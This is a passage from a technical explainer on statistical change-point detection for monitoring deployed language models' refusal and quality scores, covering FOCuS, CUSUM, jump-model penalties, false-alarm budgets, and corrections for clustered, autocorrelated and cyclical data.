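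Adding states can let a jump model detect smaller shifts. Until the first alarm, a model with several states behaves exactly like a set of CUSUMs, one for each state other than the normal one. The smallest shift it can reliably detect is half the distance from the normal state to the nearest other state. But the operator has to guess in advance where to put the added states, for example at 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations, because a record of normal behaviour contains no shifted data to fit them to.

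### FOCuS tests every size of shift

FOCuS (Functional Online CuSUM), the detector that Romano and colleagues developed, removes the need to guess. It runs Page's calculation for every possible shift μ at once:

Q(μ) = max(0, previous Q(μ) + μ(y − μ/2)).

The test statistic is the highest value of Q(μ) over all μ, positive or negative, and the alarm sounds when it reaches a threshold.

Their Proposition 1 shows that this statistic equals half the square of the largest moving-sum statistic over all window lengths. If the last w scores sum to S, the evidence for a change at the start of that window is μS − wμ²/2. This is a parabola in μ that peaks at μ = S/w, the average score in the window. Its height there is S²/(2w), which is half the square of |S|/√w, the moving-sum statistic for that window. Each starting time corresponds to one window length, so maximising over starting times is the same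 as maximising over window lengths.

A FOCuS threshold of 8 therefore corresponds to applying a moving-sum threshold of 4 to every window at once. Without noise, FOCuS would detect a shift of Δ after 16/Δ² hours, as quickly as a moving sum with the best window for that shift. In penalised segmentation, reaching 8 means that adding one change-point, where the mean leaves its known normal level, would reduce the squared error by 16.

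Testing every window directly would take longer with each new hour. FOCuS avoids this by representing each possible time of change as a piece of a parabola and pruning the pieces, as Fearnhead and Rigaill's segmentation method does. The number of pieces kept grows only with the logarithm of the record's length, and is below 15 on average after a million observations. When the alarm sounds, the piece with the highest peak gives the estimated date of the change.

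Searching over more possibilities gives more chances for a false alarm, so FOCuS needs a higher threshold than a single CUSUM. The higher threshold adds little delay. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes his proof that a CUSUM searching over shift sizes still attains the best possible delay, to a first approximation, as the run length grows.

Romano and colleagues compared detectors in simulations, setting each to an average run length of a million observations. A set of ten CUSUMs was slightly faster than FOCuS when the true shift matched one of its ten assumed sizes, but could be substantially slower when the shift fell between or outside them. With 20 CUSUMs, the differences from FOCuS were mostly small. A set of moving sums with 20 window lengths, chosen to suit the same 20 shift sizes, performed noticeably worse than the other methods. This is the most direct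 evidence against fixed windows, because even an operator who runs many of them detects shifts somewhat more slowly.

Those simulations assumed a known normal level. A second version of FOCuS estimates that level from the record as it runs, which helped substantially when only 1,000 earlier observations were available. When the training set was as long as the record before the change, the version with a fixed normal level was better at finding very small shifts.

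Romano and colleagues also tested a version of FOCuS with the biweight loss on records of processor use from Amazon's cloud service, in which experts had marked the anomalies by hand. It made 7 false detections, compared with 13 for a neural network that had previously done best on the same data, though the network was slightly quicker overall. FOCuS looks for one change, so they had to restart it after each detection, and they raised the threshold each time to avoid bursts of false alarms. A jump model needs no restart because it continues to track every state after an alarm and can report a return to normal.

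The Gaussian calculation is only approximate for refusal rates. Romano, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *focus and focus-cpt*, provide software that also handles binomial data, such as refusals out of a known number of replies, and a version that assumes no particular distribution. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, find the shortest possible delay for scores that lie between fixed limits, such as a grader's rating from 0 to 1, when the exact distributions are unknown. They also give a detector that attains this delay for long run lengths. The delay depends on how far the new distribution is from the closest distribution that would still count as normal.

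### Fewer switches in market data

Shu and colleagues compared a jump penalty with a fixed window on real data, although their window smooths labels instead of scores. Their hidden Markov model labelled each day of the S&P 500 from 1982 to 2023 and changed state 8.5 times a year. To reduce these changes, they reported the turbulent state only if it made up more than half of the most recent daily labels. A 20-day window cut the rate to 2.0 changes a year, compared with 0.8 for the jump model with λ at 35.

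The window also adds a delay of at least 10 days, however severe the change, because a new state needs a majority of the 20 labels. The jump penalty adds a delay too, but a severe change overcomes it in fewer days than a mild one.

With λ at 50, the jump model's live labels marked both the start and the end of the early 2020 crash about half a month late. Investors who followed them would have avoided a fall of about 20% but missed part of the recovery. Shu and colleagues consider this delay typical and cite an earlier study that found a median of 25 calendar days. They measured the 2020 delay against labels from the same kind of model given data for the whole year, so it shows how long the live labels took to match those assigned in hindsight.

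Half a month is about eleven trading days, or about eleven observations. On an hourly score, that many would take less than half a day. Some of the delay comes from the smoothed inputs, and an operator who supplies unsmoothed scores would avoid that part.

The jump penalty produces fewer shifts, but shift counts measure persistence, not accuracy, and a model that never switched would have the lowest count. As in the trading test, the difference in inputs may also explain part of the result. For an operator who must investigate every change of label, a reduction from 2.0 to 0.8 shifts removes more than half of the work, if the missing switches were not real changes.

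### Slower notice of brief faults

The same persistence is a disadvantage when a fault is short. With centres 1 apart and λ at 7, a shift of one standard deviation that lasts ten hours adds only 5 to the evidence on average, so it usually ends without an alarm. A single bad hour triggers the alarm by itself only if it is at least 7.5 standard deviations above normal, which is a refusal rate of about 8.7% in the running example. An alarm that tests each hour separately and has the same average run length triggers at 3.6 standard deviations, or about 6.3%.

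Statisticians call that simpler alarm a Shewhart chart. Xie and colleagues note that, for a given rate of false alarms, it has the highest probability of detecting a change in the observation where it occurs. CUSUM is better than the Shewhart chart for changes that persist, unless only detection in the first hour counts.

A limited window can help detect faults that last several hours. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) finds that a CUSUM that considers only recent starting times performs better than the classic CUSUM for short changes. When the changes lasted between 5 and 10 observations, a limit of 10 worked better than a limit of 5. An operator who knows the longest plausible duration of a fault therefore has a good reason to set a window.

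A fault that has already ended may still be visible in the record. Baron and Malov (2025), in *Practical properties of the CUSUM process*, explain that CUSUM's highest value over a period is the likelihood-ratio statistic for a temporary change within that period. They calculate thresholds that limit the chance of any false alarm over the period, and the same threshold remains valid if there were several temporary changes. An operator could check this maximum in a weekly review, using a lower threshold than the live alarm's if a false positive would do less harm there.

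The jump model also needs more inputs at the start, including a centre for each state and a realistic estimate of the noise. If the noise is 20% larger than assumed, the average run length at λ = 7 and Δ = 1 falls from about 7,000 hours to about 960. A moving sum with a calculated threshold has a similar weakness, but an operator who sets either threshold by running the detector on a long stretch of normal data will notice the extra alarms before relying on the detector.

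## How to choose the penalty

The examples so far used β = 2 log n for penalised segmentation and λ = 7 for the live jump model without justifying either value. An operator can take the penalty from a formula, study how the segmentation changes across a range of penalties, choose a penalty that gives a tolerable rate of false alarms, or test which value would have led to the best decisions.

### Information criteria

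An information criterion scores a fitted model by its misfit plus a penalty for each quantity the model estimates. In the Schwarz criterion (BIC), that penalty is log n. A new change-point adds two quantities, its date and the level that follows it, so β is 2 log n when the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

The same figure is roughly the most that noise alone can improve the fit. Giving a run of hours its own level reduces the squared error even if nothing has changed, and a year of hourly scores contains about 38 million such runs. As Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz explain, Yao's proof shows that the largest reduction is at most slightly above 2 log n, or 18, the same limit as for 8,760 independent scores. It would be about 4 log n, or 36, if the runs were independent, but overlapping runs share much of their noise. Larger penalties also satisfy the theory, but 2 log n is practically the smallest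 that does, so it gives the most power to detect real changes.

The Akaike criterion is more lenient. It sets β to 4 regardless of the record's length, which often results in far too many detected changes. *Change-in-velocity detection for multidimensional data* (2025) uses a stricter penalty that raises log n to a power above 1. With a power of 1.1, the penalty for a one-year record is about 25% higher than with a power of 1.

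The modified BIC, which Zhang and Siegmund proposed in 2007, starts from 3 log n and subtracts an amount that depends on the spacing of the changes. For one change in a year of hourly scores, the penalty is 25.8 if the change is in the middle and 18.2 if it is an hour before the end. The lower penalty near the end is a problem for monitoring, because false changes are most likely in the latest hours. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz find that the criterion works less well when it is also used to choose the dates of the changes, because it favours short segments. *Multiple change-point detection via bottom-up scanning* (2026) uses a version of the criterion only to prune a list of candidate changes, and sets the constant in front of log n by experiment.

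All these formulas need a good estimate of the noise. The usual estimate is based on the median size of the differences between successive scores, because taking differences removes the level. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz tested it on simulated records of 300 observations with two changes. With Gaussian noise, the standard penalty found the right number of changes in 99 of 100 records. With heavier-tailed Laplacian noise of the same variance, it did so in only 29 and found nearly five changes on average, mostly because the noise estimate was too low. Supplying the true variance raised the number of correct records from 29 to 63, and estimating the noise around a moving median worked equally well. Correlation between neighbouring scores also makes the usual estimate too low.

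A wrong model of what happens within a regime does even more damage. *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* (Haynes, Eckley and Fearnhead, 2014) applied the Schwarz penalty to the borehole data after removing the outliers. The level drifts slowly within each layer of rock, and the method used 218 segments to follow the drift, when about 12 looked sensible.

For sparse jump models, the criteria that Cortese and colleagues published in April 2026 choose K, λ and the feature limit κ together. Cortese (2023), in *Statistical Modeling and Temporal Clustering of Multivariate Time-Series*, gives the formulas of an earlier version. The operator fits the model for many combinations of settings and keeps the one with the lowest value of

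misfit + 2T log K + a × K × (selected features + switches),

where T is the number of observations. The weight *a* is 2 in the Akaike version and log T in the Schwarz version. In a third version, named after Fan and Tang, it is log(log T) × log p, where p is the number of features supplied. Cortese simulated data with 300 features, of which 200 were useless. The Fan–Tang version chose the right number of states in every setting except one, with four states and only 300 observations. The Akaike version always chose wrongly in the main simulations when there were two states.

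This evidence is hard to apply to monitoring. If an operator tracks a single score, log p is zero, so the Fan–Tang version has no penalty on switches. The simulated regimes were also short, averaging at most ten observations, though all three versions did better as regimes grew longer.

The choice of K also depends on the analyst's guess at the numbers of states, features and switches, because in practice Cortese replaces the product in the formula with a linear approximation around those numbers. For 27 years of stock-index data, the expected number of switches was about 1,700, while the durations in the fitted model imply about 58. Using 58 would have cut the penalty for a third state by more than two-thirds. Cortese warns that the result is sensitive to the expected number of switches and recommends setting it high, because a low value can lead to too many states.

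### The penalty path

Instead of trusting one formula, an operator can compute the best segmentation for every β in a range and see which change-points survive. Consider again the sycophancy score in the GPT-4o example, with 50 normal hours, 60 hours at 4 standard deviations above normal after the update, 24 hours at 2 above after the prompt patch, and 50 normal hours after the rollback. Without noise, the results are:

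| Penalty β | Change-points in the best fit |
|---|---|
| below 65 | update, patch, rollback |
| 65 to 270 | update, patch |
| above 270 | none |

No value of the penalty gives exactly one change-point, because a rise followed by a return to normal requires two. Noise would add false changes at low penalties, mostly below the standard value of 10.4. All three real changes are still detected at six times that value, which is strong evidence that they are not noise.

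CROPS (Changepoints for a Range of Penalties), the algorithm that Haynes and colleagues introduced, finds every row of such a table without trying every penalty. It relies on the fact that raising β never increases the number of changes. In the example, it works as follows:

1. Run PELT at both ends of the range. At β = 5 there are three changes and at β = 300 there are none.
2. Find the penalty at which these two fits have the same total cost. The fit with no changes has 605 more squared error and three fewer penalties, so the costs are equal at 605/3, or 202.
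3. Run PELT there. It finds a new fit with two changes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on each side of the new fit. Stop when two neighbouring fits differ by at most one change, or when a run finds nothing new.

Here that takes four runs. In general, it takes at most two more runs than the difference between the numbers of changes at the two ends of the penalty range. On simulated records of 20,000 observations, CROPS was 10 to 100 times faster than computing the best fit for each number of changes separately. CROPS also works for a jump model with fixed centres, because dynamic programming then finds the exact minimum. If the centres have to be refitted for each λ, the fitting loop may stop at a poor solution, and the number of switches may not fall steadily as λ increases.

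Haynes and colleagues choose a point on the path by plotting the misfit against the number of segments and looking for an elbow, where extra segments stop reducing the misfit much. In the borehole data, fits with 10, 11 and 12 segments were all near the elbow, and Haynes and colleagues preferred 12 by eye. *Choosing the penalty in nonparametric regression* (2026) describes an automatic rule, the dimension jump, which finds the penalty at which the number of changes drops most sharply and then doubles that penalty. One very large change can mislead rules of this kind. *Localizing Mean Shifts in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressive Models* (2026) allows for an extra group of exceptionally large jumps in misfit, which can occur when removing one of the last few changes merges two long and very different segments.

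Whether a change-point survives as the penalty rises depends on the size and duration of the shift, which may have little to do with its importance. A three-hour fault of 2 standard deviations in the middle of a long record disappears from the path once β exceeds 6, however much harm it did. A slow drift can produce change-points that survive very large penalties, although nothing changed suddenly. The path is most useful for reviewing a finished record, where someone can compare the dates of the surviving change-points with a deployment log. An operator can't use it to estimate how often a live monitor will raise false alarms.

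### A false-alarm budget

For live monitoring, the operator can start from how many false alarms staff will tolerate. On hourly data, a two-state jump model runs for at least e^λ hours on average before a false alarm, so a limit of one false alarm a year gives λ = log 8,760, or about 9.1. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation then takes about 18 hours.

Penalised segmentation uses the full squared distance, so on its scale this λ becomes 18.2, the same as 2 log n for a one-year record. For longer records the two penalties differ, because 2 log n grows with the length of the record while the budget stays fixed.

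Few operators track only one score. Suppose there are 200, perhaps 20 measures in each of 10 languages, and staff still accept only one false alarm a year in total. Each score can then have one false alarm every 200 years, which requires λ = log(200 × 8,760), or 14.4. The delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation rises from about 18 hours to 29. The scores don't need to be independent for this calculation, because expected numbers of false alarms add up either way.

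The budget can be split unequally. If half of it goes to the ten most important scores, their λ is 12.1 and their detection delay is about 24 hours. The other 190 scores share the rest, with a λ of 15.0 and a delay of 30 hours. Compared with an equal split, changes in the important scores are detected almost five hours sooner, and changes in the others about one hour later.

Another option is to combine the scores. *gridcp* (2026), a paper on Python software for live detection, describes statistics that take either the maximum or the sum of the scores. The maximum suits a fault that affects one score, and the sum suits a fault that moves many scores slightly. The paper calls its theoretical penalty "generally very conservative".

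The e^λ bound is conservative too. If the noise is independent and Gaussian and the centres are one standard deviation apart, a λ of about 7.2 is enough to limit false alarms to one a year on one score, and about 12.5 is enough for the same total across 200 scores. The delays fall to about 14 and 25 hours, respectively. But a run length of 200 years depends on extremely rare combinations of scores, where the Gaussian assumption is least reliable. A year of normal logs for all 200 scores can be used as a rough check, because it should contain about one false alarm, and ten would show that the noise model is wrong.

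A false-alarm budget also does not account for the harm caused by a late alarm. A limit of one false alarm a year might be sensible for a score that tracks answer length but far too strict for one that tracks dangerous advice.

### Validation on outcomes

At the start of each month, Shu and colleagues test every candidate λ on the previous eight years. They trade on the resulting states with the same delay and costs as in their main test, and use the λ with the highest Sharpe ratio for the coming month. The test uses only the states that the model would have reported live. States fitted in hindsight date the changes better because they use later data, so a λ tuned on them may do worse in live use. Eight years is still a short test, since a Sharpe ratio over that period has a standard error of about 0.35. The candidates hold the same investment on most days, which reduces the error in comparing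 them, but luck may still affect which one scores highest.

Monitoring has no equivalent of the daily market return, which provides about 2,000 results in eight years for evaluating every candidate λ, whichever state the jump model reports. If a fault in a chatbot goes unnoticed for a day, nobody records how much harm it did, and complaints or cancelled subscriptions arrive late and have many other causes. The log also depends on earlier decisions. If staff rolled back a bad update after six hours, the log contains only six hours of the fault, so it can't be used to work out when a slower detector would have found it.

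The operator can build a substitute from three costs:

total cost = (cost of a false alarm × false alarms) + (cost of an hour's delay × hours of delay) + (cost of a missed change × missed changes).

Suppose a false alarm costs $500 in staff time, each hour of delay costs $100, and the score has six lasting shifts a year, each of one standard deviation. With centres one standard deviation apart, there are about 1,370e^(−λ) false alarms a year, and the six delays add up to 12λ hours. Lasting shifts of this size are always found eventually, so the third term is zero. The total cost is lowest at λ = 6.3, at about $8,800 a year, with about 2.4 false alarms a year and an average delay of just under 13 hours. The λ of 9.1 from the budget of one false alarm a year would cost about $11,000 a year.

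These costs are guesses, but λ depends only on the logarithm of their ratio. An operator who set the cost of delay ten times too low would choose a λ of 8.6 and pay $10,500, about 19% more than necessary. Setting it ten times too high would lower λ to 4.0 and nearly double the cost, to $16,900, because false alarms would become much more frequent. It is therefore cheaper to err towards a higher λ, provided that faults last until someone finds them. The case for a higher λ is weaker when faults are short, because it misses more of them.

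The operator can count missed changes by replaying old logs through the detector, one hour at a time, for each candidate λ, and comparing its alarms with the dates of known updates in the deployment record. Some updates will not have affected the score, so failing to flag them should not count as a miss. An apparent false alarm may also be a real change that nobody recorded. Known updates are few, so the estimated miss rate is imprecise. If a detector misses one of six, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from under 1% to 64%.

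Inserting artificial changes gives a larger sample. For example, relabelling one in 96 non-refusals as a refusal raises the refusal rate from 4% to 5% and keeps the log's real noise and daily pattern. The operator can repeat this at hundreds of random times, varying the size and duration of the change, but it tests only the faults that someone thought to insert. Real modifications to a model, such as those in the TinyChange benchmark, make a more realistic test. With either method, the operator should choose λ on an earlier part of the log and measure its performance on a later part, because the best of many candidates will look better than it is on the data used to choose it.

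Known dates can also be built into the penalty. *Pi-Change* (2026) modifies PELT by raising the penalty at times when outside information gives no reason to expect a change, and recommends a maximum increase about as large as β. With a year of hourly data, if the penalty were doubled between releases, a shift of 2 standard deviations would have to last ten hours instead of five to justify a change-point. This may suit an operator who wants to know which releases had an effect, but it is a poor choice for catching unannounced changes and server faults, which are the main reason to monitor between releases. Dates used in this way can't also be used to test the results independently.

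### How many states

The best number of states depends on the data. Two or three sufficed for stock indexes, but *Generalized Information Criteria for Sparse Statistical Jump Models* (Cortese, Kolm and Lindström, 2023) found that four fitted cryptocurrency returns best. Cortese advises against considering more than about six when the aim is to find recurring states, because the criterion may then select many states that each occur only once. If no state recurs, the jump model becomes penalised segmentation.

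A state is worth adding if it recurs in a later part of the log and staff would respond to it differently. For example, a provider switching to a lighter model at peak hours would meet both conditions. A single past outage meets neither condition, but an operator may still want to define a state by hand for faults of that size.

Noise can cause a false alarm through each added state. Raising λ by log(K − 1) keeps the same guarantee with K states. Going from two states to four therefore adds 1.1 to λ and about two hours to the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation. This added delay is modest given that four states cover several sizes of shift, and the increase actually needed is smaller because the states respond to much of the same noise.

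### When to reset the penalty

A value of λ is meaningful only for a particular measure of misfit. Values of 50 to 100 are typical in Shu and colleagues' model, but *Statistical Jump Model for Mixed-Type Data with Missing Data Imputation* searches between 0 and 1 because it uses the Gower distance, which scales the difference in each feature to between 0 and 1. Its results stopped changing once λ exceeded about 0.9.

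With squared distance, halving a score's unit doubles every value and quadruples the misfit, so λ must be four times as large to have the same effect. Standardising the scores prevents this, but the result depends on which standard deviation is used. In the earlier series that alternates between two levels 2 standard deviations apart, the standard deviation of the whole record is √2 times the standard deviation within each regime. Dividing by the whole-record value halves all the squared distances, so a λ of 9.1 acts like 18.2 and detection takes twice as long. The operator should scale by the standard deviation within a regime, and check the scale again after refitting the model to a record that contains a new fault.

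Adding a feature can have the opposite effect. Suppose an operator adds a second refusal score that is an exact copy of the first. Each hour's evidence counts twice, so a λ of 9.1 acts like 4.5, and the guaranteed time between false alarms falls from a year to about four days. Few features are exact copies, but a keyword rule and a grading model that label the same replies will agree most of the time. After any change to the features, the operator should rerun the detector on normal logs and set λ again.

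## What goes wrong when observations are not independent

Dependence between observations has much the same effect as adding a copied feature. If one refusal makes the next more likely, two refusals in a row are weaker evidence of a change than they would be if refusals were independent. Most of the thresholds and penalties described so far assume independent scores, but the logs of a deployed language model violate that assumption in several ways.

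### Where the dependence comes from

Many replies belong to the same session or user. *ServeGen* (2025), a study of production traffic, found 57,205 conversations with more than one turn in 12 hours of requests to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. These conversations averaged 3.3 requests each. A single user can account for far more requests than a single conversation. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests to a platform that hosts thousands of models and found that most models, including many heavily used ones, received most of their traffic from relatively few users.

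Retries put nearly the same event into the log several times. Suppose users resend every refused request until they get an answer, and the model refuses each resend half the time. Each initial refusal then adds an average of two refusals to the log, including itself, and the hourly count has three times the variance of independent refusals with the same average. Software also retries failed requests automatically. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) allowed up to 15 retries per request in its measurements, so a log of every attempt could record one server fault 16 times.

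Unrelated users can also affect each other through the servers they share. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, the wait for the first token rose sharply once a server passed a certain load, especially for long prompts. A score based on response times would therefore rise for everyone on that server at the same time.

Some dependence comes from the monitor's own calculations. Successive hourly values of a 24-hour moving average share most of their data, as overlapping test windows do, so their correlation is 0.96 even if the hourly scores are independent. Similarly, in finance, a smoothed average of independent daily values has a correlation of 0.93 from one day to the next with the shortest half-life that Shu and colleagues use.

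### How much a clustered reply is worth

The intra-class correlation, ρ, measures how alike the replies within a session are. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between sessions. With m replies in every session, clustering multiplies the variance of the overall rate by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

a factor called the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Leslie Kish's work on surveys in 1965.

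If each session has ten replies and the correlation between replies in the same session is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. In the running example, the standard deviation of the hourly refusal rate rises from 0.62 to 0.85 percentage points, and 1,000 replies carry as much information as 526 independent ones. A rise in refusals from 4% to 5% is then a shift of 1.2 standard deviations instead of 1.6.

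False alarms increase by more than these figures imply, because their rate depends on the tail of the distribution. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that the design effect corrects only the variance, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the event's probability varies between clusters. Under that model, the alarm at 59 refusals an hour gives a false alarm about every two days, instead of every two and a half weeks.

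For a given mean cluster size, the design effect is larger when clusters differ in size. Suppose one application sends 200 of the hour's 1,000 requests and 800 other users send one each. The formula still works if m is the cluster size averaged over requests rather than over clusters, which is 40.8 here. With the same correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 5.0, although 80% of the requests are independent.

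Correlations can be well above 0.1 when the same prompt is repeated. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and measured a correlation of 0.258 within prompts. The design effect was 5.9, so the 2,400 answers held about as much information as 407 independent ones. This loss applies to conclusions about prompts in general. A monitor that sends the same probe prompts every hour avoids it, because a prompt that often triggers refusals raises the score equally before and after a change. With a correlation of 0.258, the hourly noise in the probe score would have about 26% less variance than if the monitor sent new, unrelated prompts each hour.

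### Noise that carries over to the next hour

If a heavy user stays active for an afternoon, the hourly scores will also be correlated with earlier hourly scores, which is called autocorrelation. Nixon and colleagues found that busy and quiet periods tend to persist for many models, so the mix of users probably persists too.

The simplest model of such noise is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1). Each hour's noise is φ times the previous hour's, plus a new independent random term. With φ = 0.5, the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring hours and halves with each additional hour of separation.

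For an average over many hours, what matters is the long-run variance, the sum of the covariances at all lags. Lee, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2009), in *Monitoring autocorrelated processes using a distribution-free tabular CUSUM chart*, estimate this quantity from a stretch of training data. If the hourly variance is 1 and φ is 0.5, the long-run variance is

1 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 3.

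The factor of 2 is there because each hour is correlated with both earlier and later ones.

A diffusion approximation gives a rough estimate of the effect on CUSUM by replacing the hourly steps of the running sum with continuous random motion that has the same average drift and long-run variance. Tripling the long-run variance raises the chance that an attempt reaches the threshold from about e^(−λ) to about e^(−λ/3). At λ = 7, the average run length falls from the order of e^7, or 1,097 hours, to the order of e^(7/3), or 10 hours.

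These are orders of magnitude, and the first is too low, since the actual run length for independent scores is about 7,000 hours when the centres are one standard deviation apart. *A distribution-free tabular CUSUM chart for autocorrelated data* (Kim, Alexopoulos and colleagues) extends a more detailed approximation to correlated scores, and a calculation of that kind gives roughly 100 hours. An operator who expected a false alarm every nine or ten months would get one about every four days.

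Raising λ to about 19 restores the run length of 7,000 hours but increases the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 14 hours to about 38. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) also reports that CUSUM has difficulty detecting shifts when the correlation is positive.

### When day and night become regimes

What users ask a deployed model varies with the time of day and the day of the week. In *It's About Time* (2025), Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues classified 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. On desktop computers, work and careers were the top topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Programming was more common than games on weekdays and less common at weekends. Because models refuse some kinds of request more often than others, a refusal rate could follow the same daily and weekly cycles.

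Suppose the refusal rate is 4.9% for 12 daytime hours and 3.1% for 12 night hours, which is 1.5 standard deviations above and below the 4% average. If misfit is half the squared distance, describing all the hours with one state adds 13.5 to the misfit every half-day. A two-state jump model therefore switches every morning and evening whenever λ is below 13.5. Its two regimes are day and night, and both labels describe the data accurately.

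If a fault at night raises the refusal rate from 3.1% to 4.9%, the jump model assigns those hours to the daytime state. An operator looking only at the usual daily switches between states could easily miss the fault.

Raising λ above 13.5 removes the daily switches but also hides real changes. For example, if a fault of 3 standard deviations lasts five hours in the middle of a record with no cycle, giving it a separate state reduces the misfit by 22.5. This justifies two switches at λ = 7, where they add 14, but not at λ = 14, where they add 28. The penalty filters changes by how much fitting them reduces the misfit, and fitting a daily cycle reduces it more than fitting many faults does.

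Penalised segmentation does no better, because with the standard penalty for a year of hourly scores it would place a change-point at every morning and evening, about 730 in total. A moving sum does better with a window of exactly 24 hours, because the window always contains a full day and the daily cycle cancels. A window of 168 hours also cancels a weekly cycle, but it responds more slowly.

Probe prompts remove the effect of changing topics, but the servers might still behave differently at busy times. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. They attributed 20% of the variance in its average score to daily and weekly cycles, and suggested that providers may use methods that need less computation when load is heavy.

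The evidence that scores follow a cycle is weak. Tschisgale and Wulff tested about 88 frequencies, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, so four or five peaks should pass by chance. They found six. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten independent scores would have a variance of about 0.0068 even without a cycle. The published peaks and percentages imply a total variance of about 0.0069, so a cycle could explain very little of it. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on one task over five days and found faster responses at the weekend but fairly stable quality. An operator should check for a cycle in the probe scores before correcting for one, and should expect to see one in response times first.

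### Removing what can be predicted

An operator can deal with these kinds of dependence in order:

1. Combine the replies from each session into one score.
2. Subtract the usual daily and weekly cycle.
3. Estimate the autocorrelation that remains. Either filter it out before segmenting, or multiply the penalty by the long-run variance.
4. Set the final threshold by running the detector on resampled blocks of normal data.

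Combining replies by session lets us estimate the noise correctly, because the spread between session averages reflects the correlation within sessions. It doesn't reduce the noise. If every session has ten replies, the average of the session rates equals the overall refusal rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a clustered standard error that accounts for the same correlation in groups of any size, by adding the products of deviations for every pair of scores in a group.

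The operator also has to decide when a session ends. Nixon and colleagues found that 99% of repeat requests from the same user to the same model came within 15 minutes of the previous one, so closing a session after 15 minutes of silence would separate few requests from the ones before them. Sessions from a user who returns throughout the day are still not independent. Giving every user equal weight limits the influence of the application that sends 200 requests, but the score then describes the average user instead of the average reply, and a fault that affects only that application would barely change it.

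To remove the cycle, the operator can average past scores for each of the 168 hours of the week and subtract the matching average from each new score. With eight weeks of data, each average has a standard error of 0.35 standard deviations, and the same errors return every week as a small false cycle. The operator can instead average by hour of day, separately for weekdays and weekends, which needs only 48 averages. This lowers the standard error for weekday hours to 0.16 but leaves real differences between Monday and Friday in the scores. Medians are safer than means if the eight weeks may contain a fault.

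Subtracting the usual cycle also removes any fault that recurs on the same schedule. If a provider switches to a lighter model at every evening peak, the drop in quality becomes part of the estimated cycle and no longer appears in the corrected score. Before discarding the estimated cycle, the operator should therefore compare it with the cycle in the probe scores.

Filtering removes autocorrelation by subtracting the part of each score that the previous score predicts. With φ = 0.5, the filtered score is yₜ − 0.5yₜ₋₁, and its noise is independent with a standard deviation of 0.87. A lasting shift of 1 appears in full in the first filtered hour, but after that only as 0.5, or 0.58 standard deviations of the filtered noise, because half of the new level is subtracted. CUSUM with centres that far apart and λ = 7 needs about 42 hours to detect the shift, which is the same delay as using the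 unfiltered scores with λ tripled. Filtering therefore can't recover the information about a small, lasting shift that is lost to correlation.

Filtering helps much more with a large jump in strongly correlated noise. With φ = 0.9, the fresh noise in each hour has a standard deviation 0.44 times that of the original score. A jump of 2 standard deviations in the original score is therefore 4.6 standard deviations of the fresh noise in the first filtered hour, so it stands out immediately even though the series varies a good deal over longer periods.

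*Localizing Mean Shifts in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressive Models* uses filtering to date a change more precisely. The procedure finds a rough date from the raw data, estimates the autocorrelation from observations well away from that date, then filters the series and searches again. In one simulation with 400 series and 500 observations, the true change was at observation 250. The estimate was 265 from the raw data and 247 after filtering. The first filtered values after a change mix the old and new levels, so the paper also includes a version that corrects for this.

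### Segmenting a series that wanders

*Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (Romano, Rigaill and colleagues, 2020) introduces DeCAFS (Detecting Changes in Autocorrelated and Fluctuating Signals), which estimates the level and the change-points together while allowing for AR(1) noise. The method also lets the level drift slightly between abrupt changes, as a random walk.

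The method minimises the sum, over all hours, of two costs. One is the squared fresh noise, divided by its variance σ_ν²:

[(yₜ − μₜ) − φ(yₜ₋₁ − μₜ₋₁)]² / σ_ν²,

where μₜ is the level at hour t. The other is the cost of moving the level:

min[(μₜ − μₜ₋₁)² / σ_η², β],

where σ_η is the typical size of the hourly drift. Small moves add little to the total. Once a move is large enough for its squared cost to exceed β, it costs β instead and counts as a change-point. With β = 18.2 and a typical drift of 0.1 standard deviations an hour, the level must move by more than 0.43 in one hour to count.

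PELT can't minimise this total, because it has to compute each segment's misfit separately. The noise carries over from one segment to the next, so the misfit just after a change-point depends on the level just before it. DeCAFS avoids this problem by storing the lowest total for every possible current level, as Fearnhead and Rigaill's method does for outliers.

Romano and colleagues tested DeCAFS on simulated series with no changes, with 19 varied changes, with upward steps only, and with alternating steps up and down. They ran each test 100 times and counted a detected change as correct if it was within two observations of a real one. Ordinary segmentation, with its penalty raised to allow for the correlation, did surprisingly well until φ exceeded about 0.5. Above that, DeCAFS was the most accurate method, except on series with no changes, where another method, AR1Seg, gave fewer false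 alarms.

Multiplying the penalty by the long-run variance may be enough for a monitor with moderate autocorrelation. In the example with φ = 0.5, this raises the standard penalty for a year of hourly scores from 18.2 to 54.5. The correction works less well when the level itself drifts. On the borehole data, a raised penalty still produced too many changes, while DeCAFS with its default settings divided the data much more sensibly.

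Drift also limits what any method can find. If the level follows a random walk, data from hours far from a suspected change provide little information about the level next to it, so lengthening the record eventually stops adding evidence for a change. In the simulations, every method's accuracy fell quickly as the drift increased, though DeCAFS remained the most accurate.

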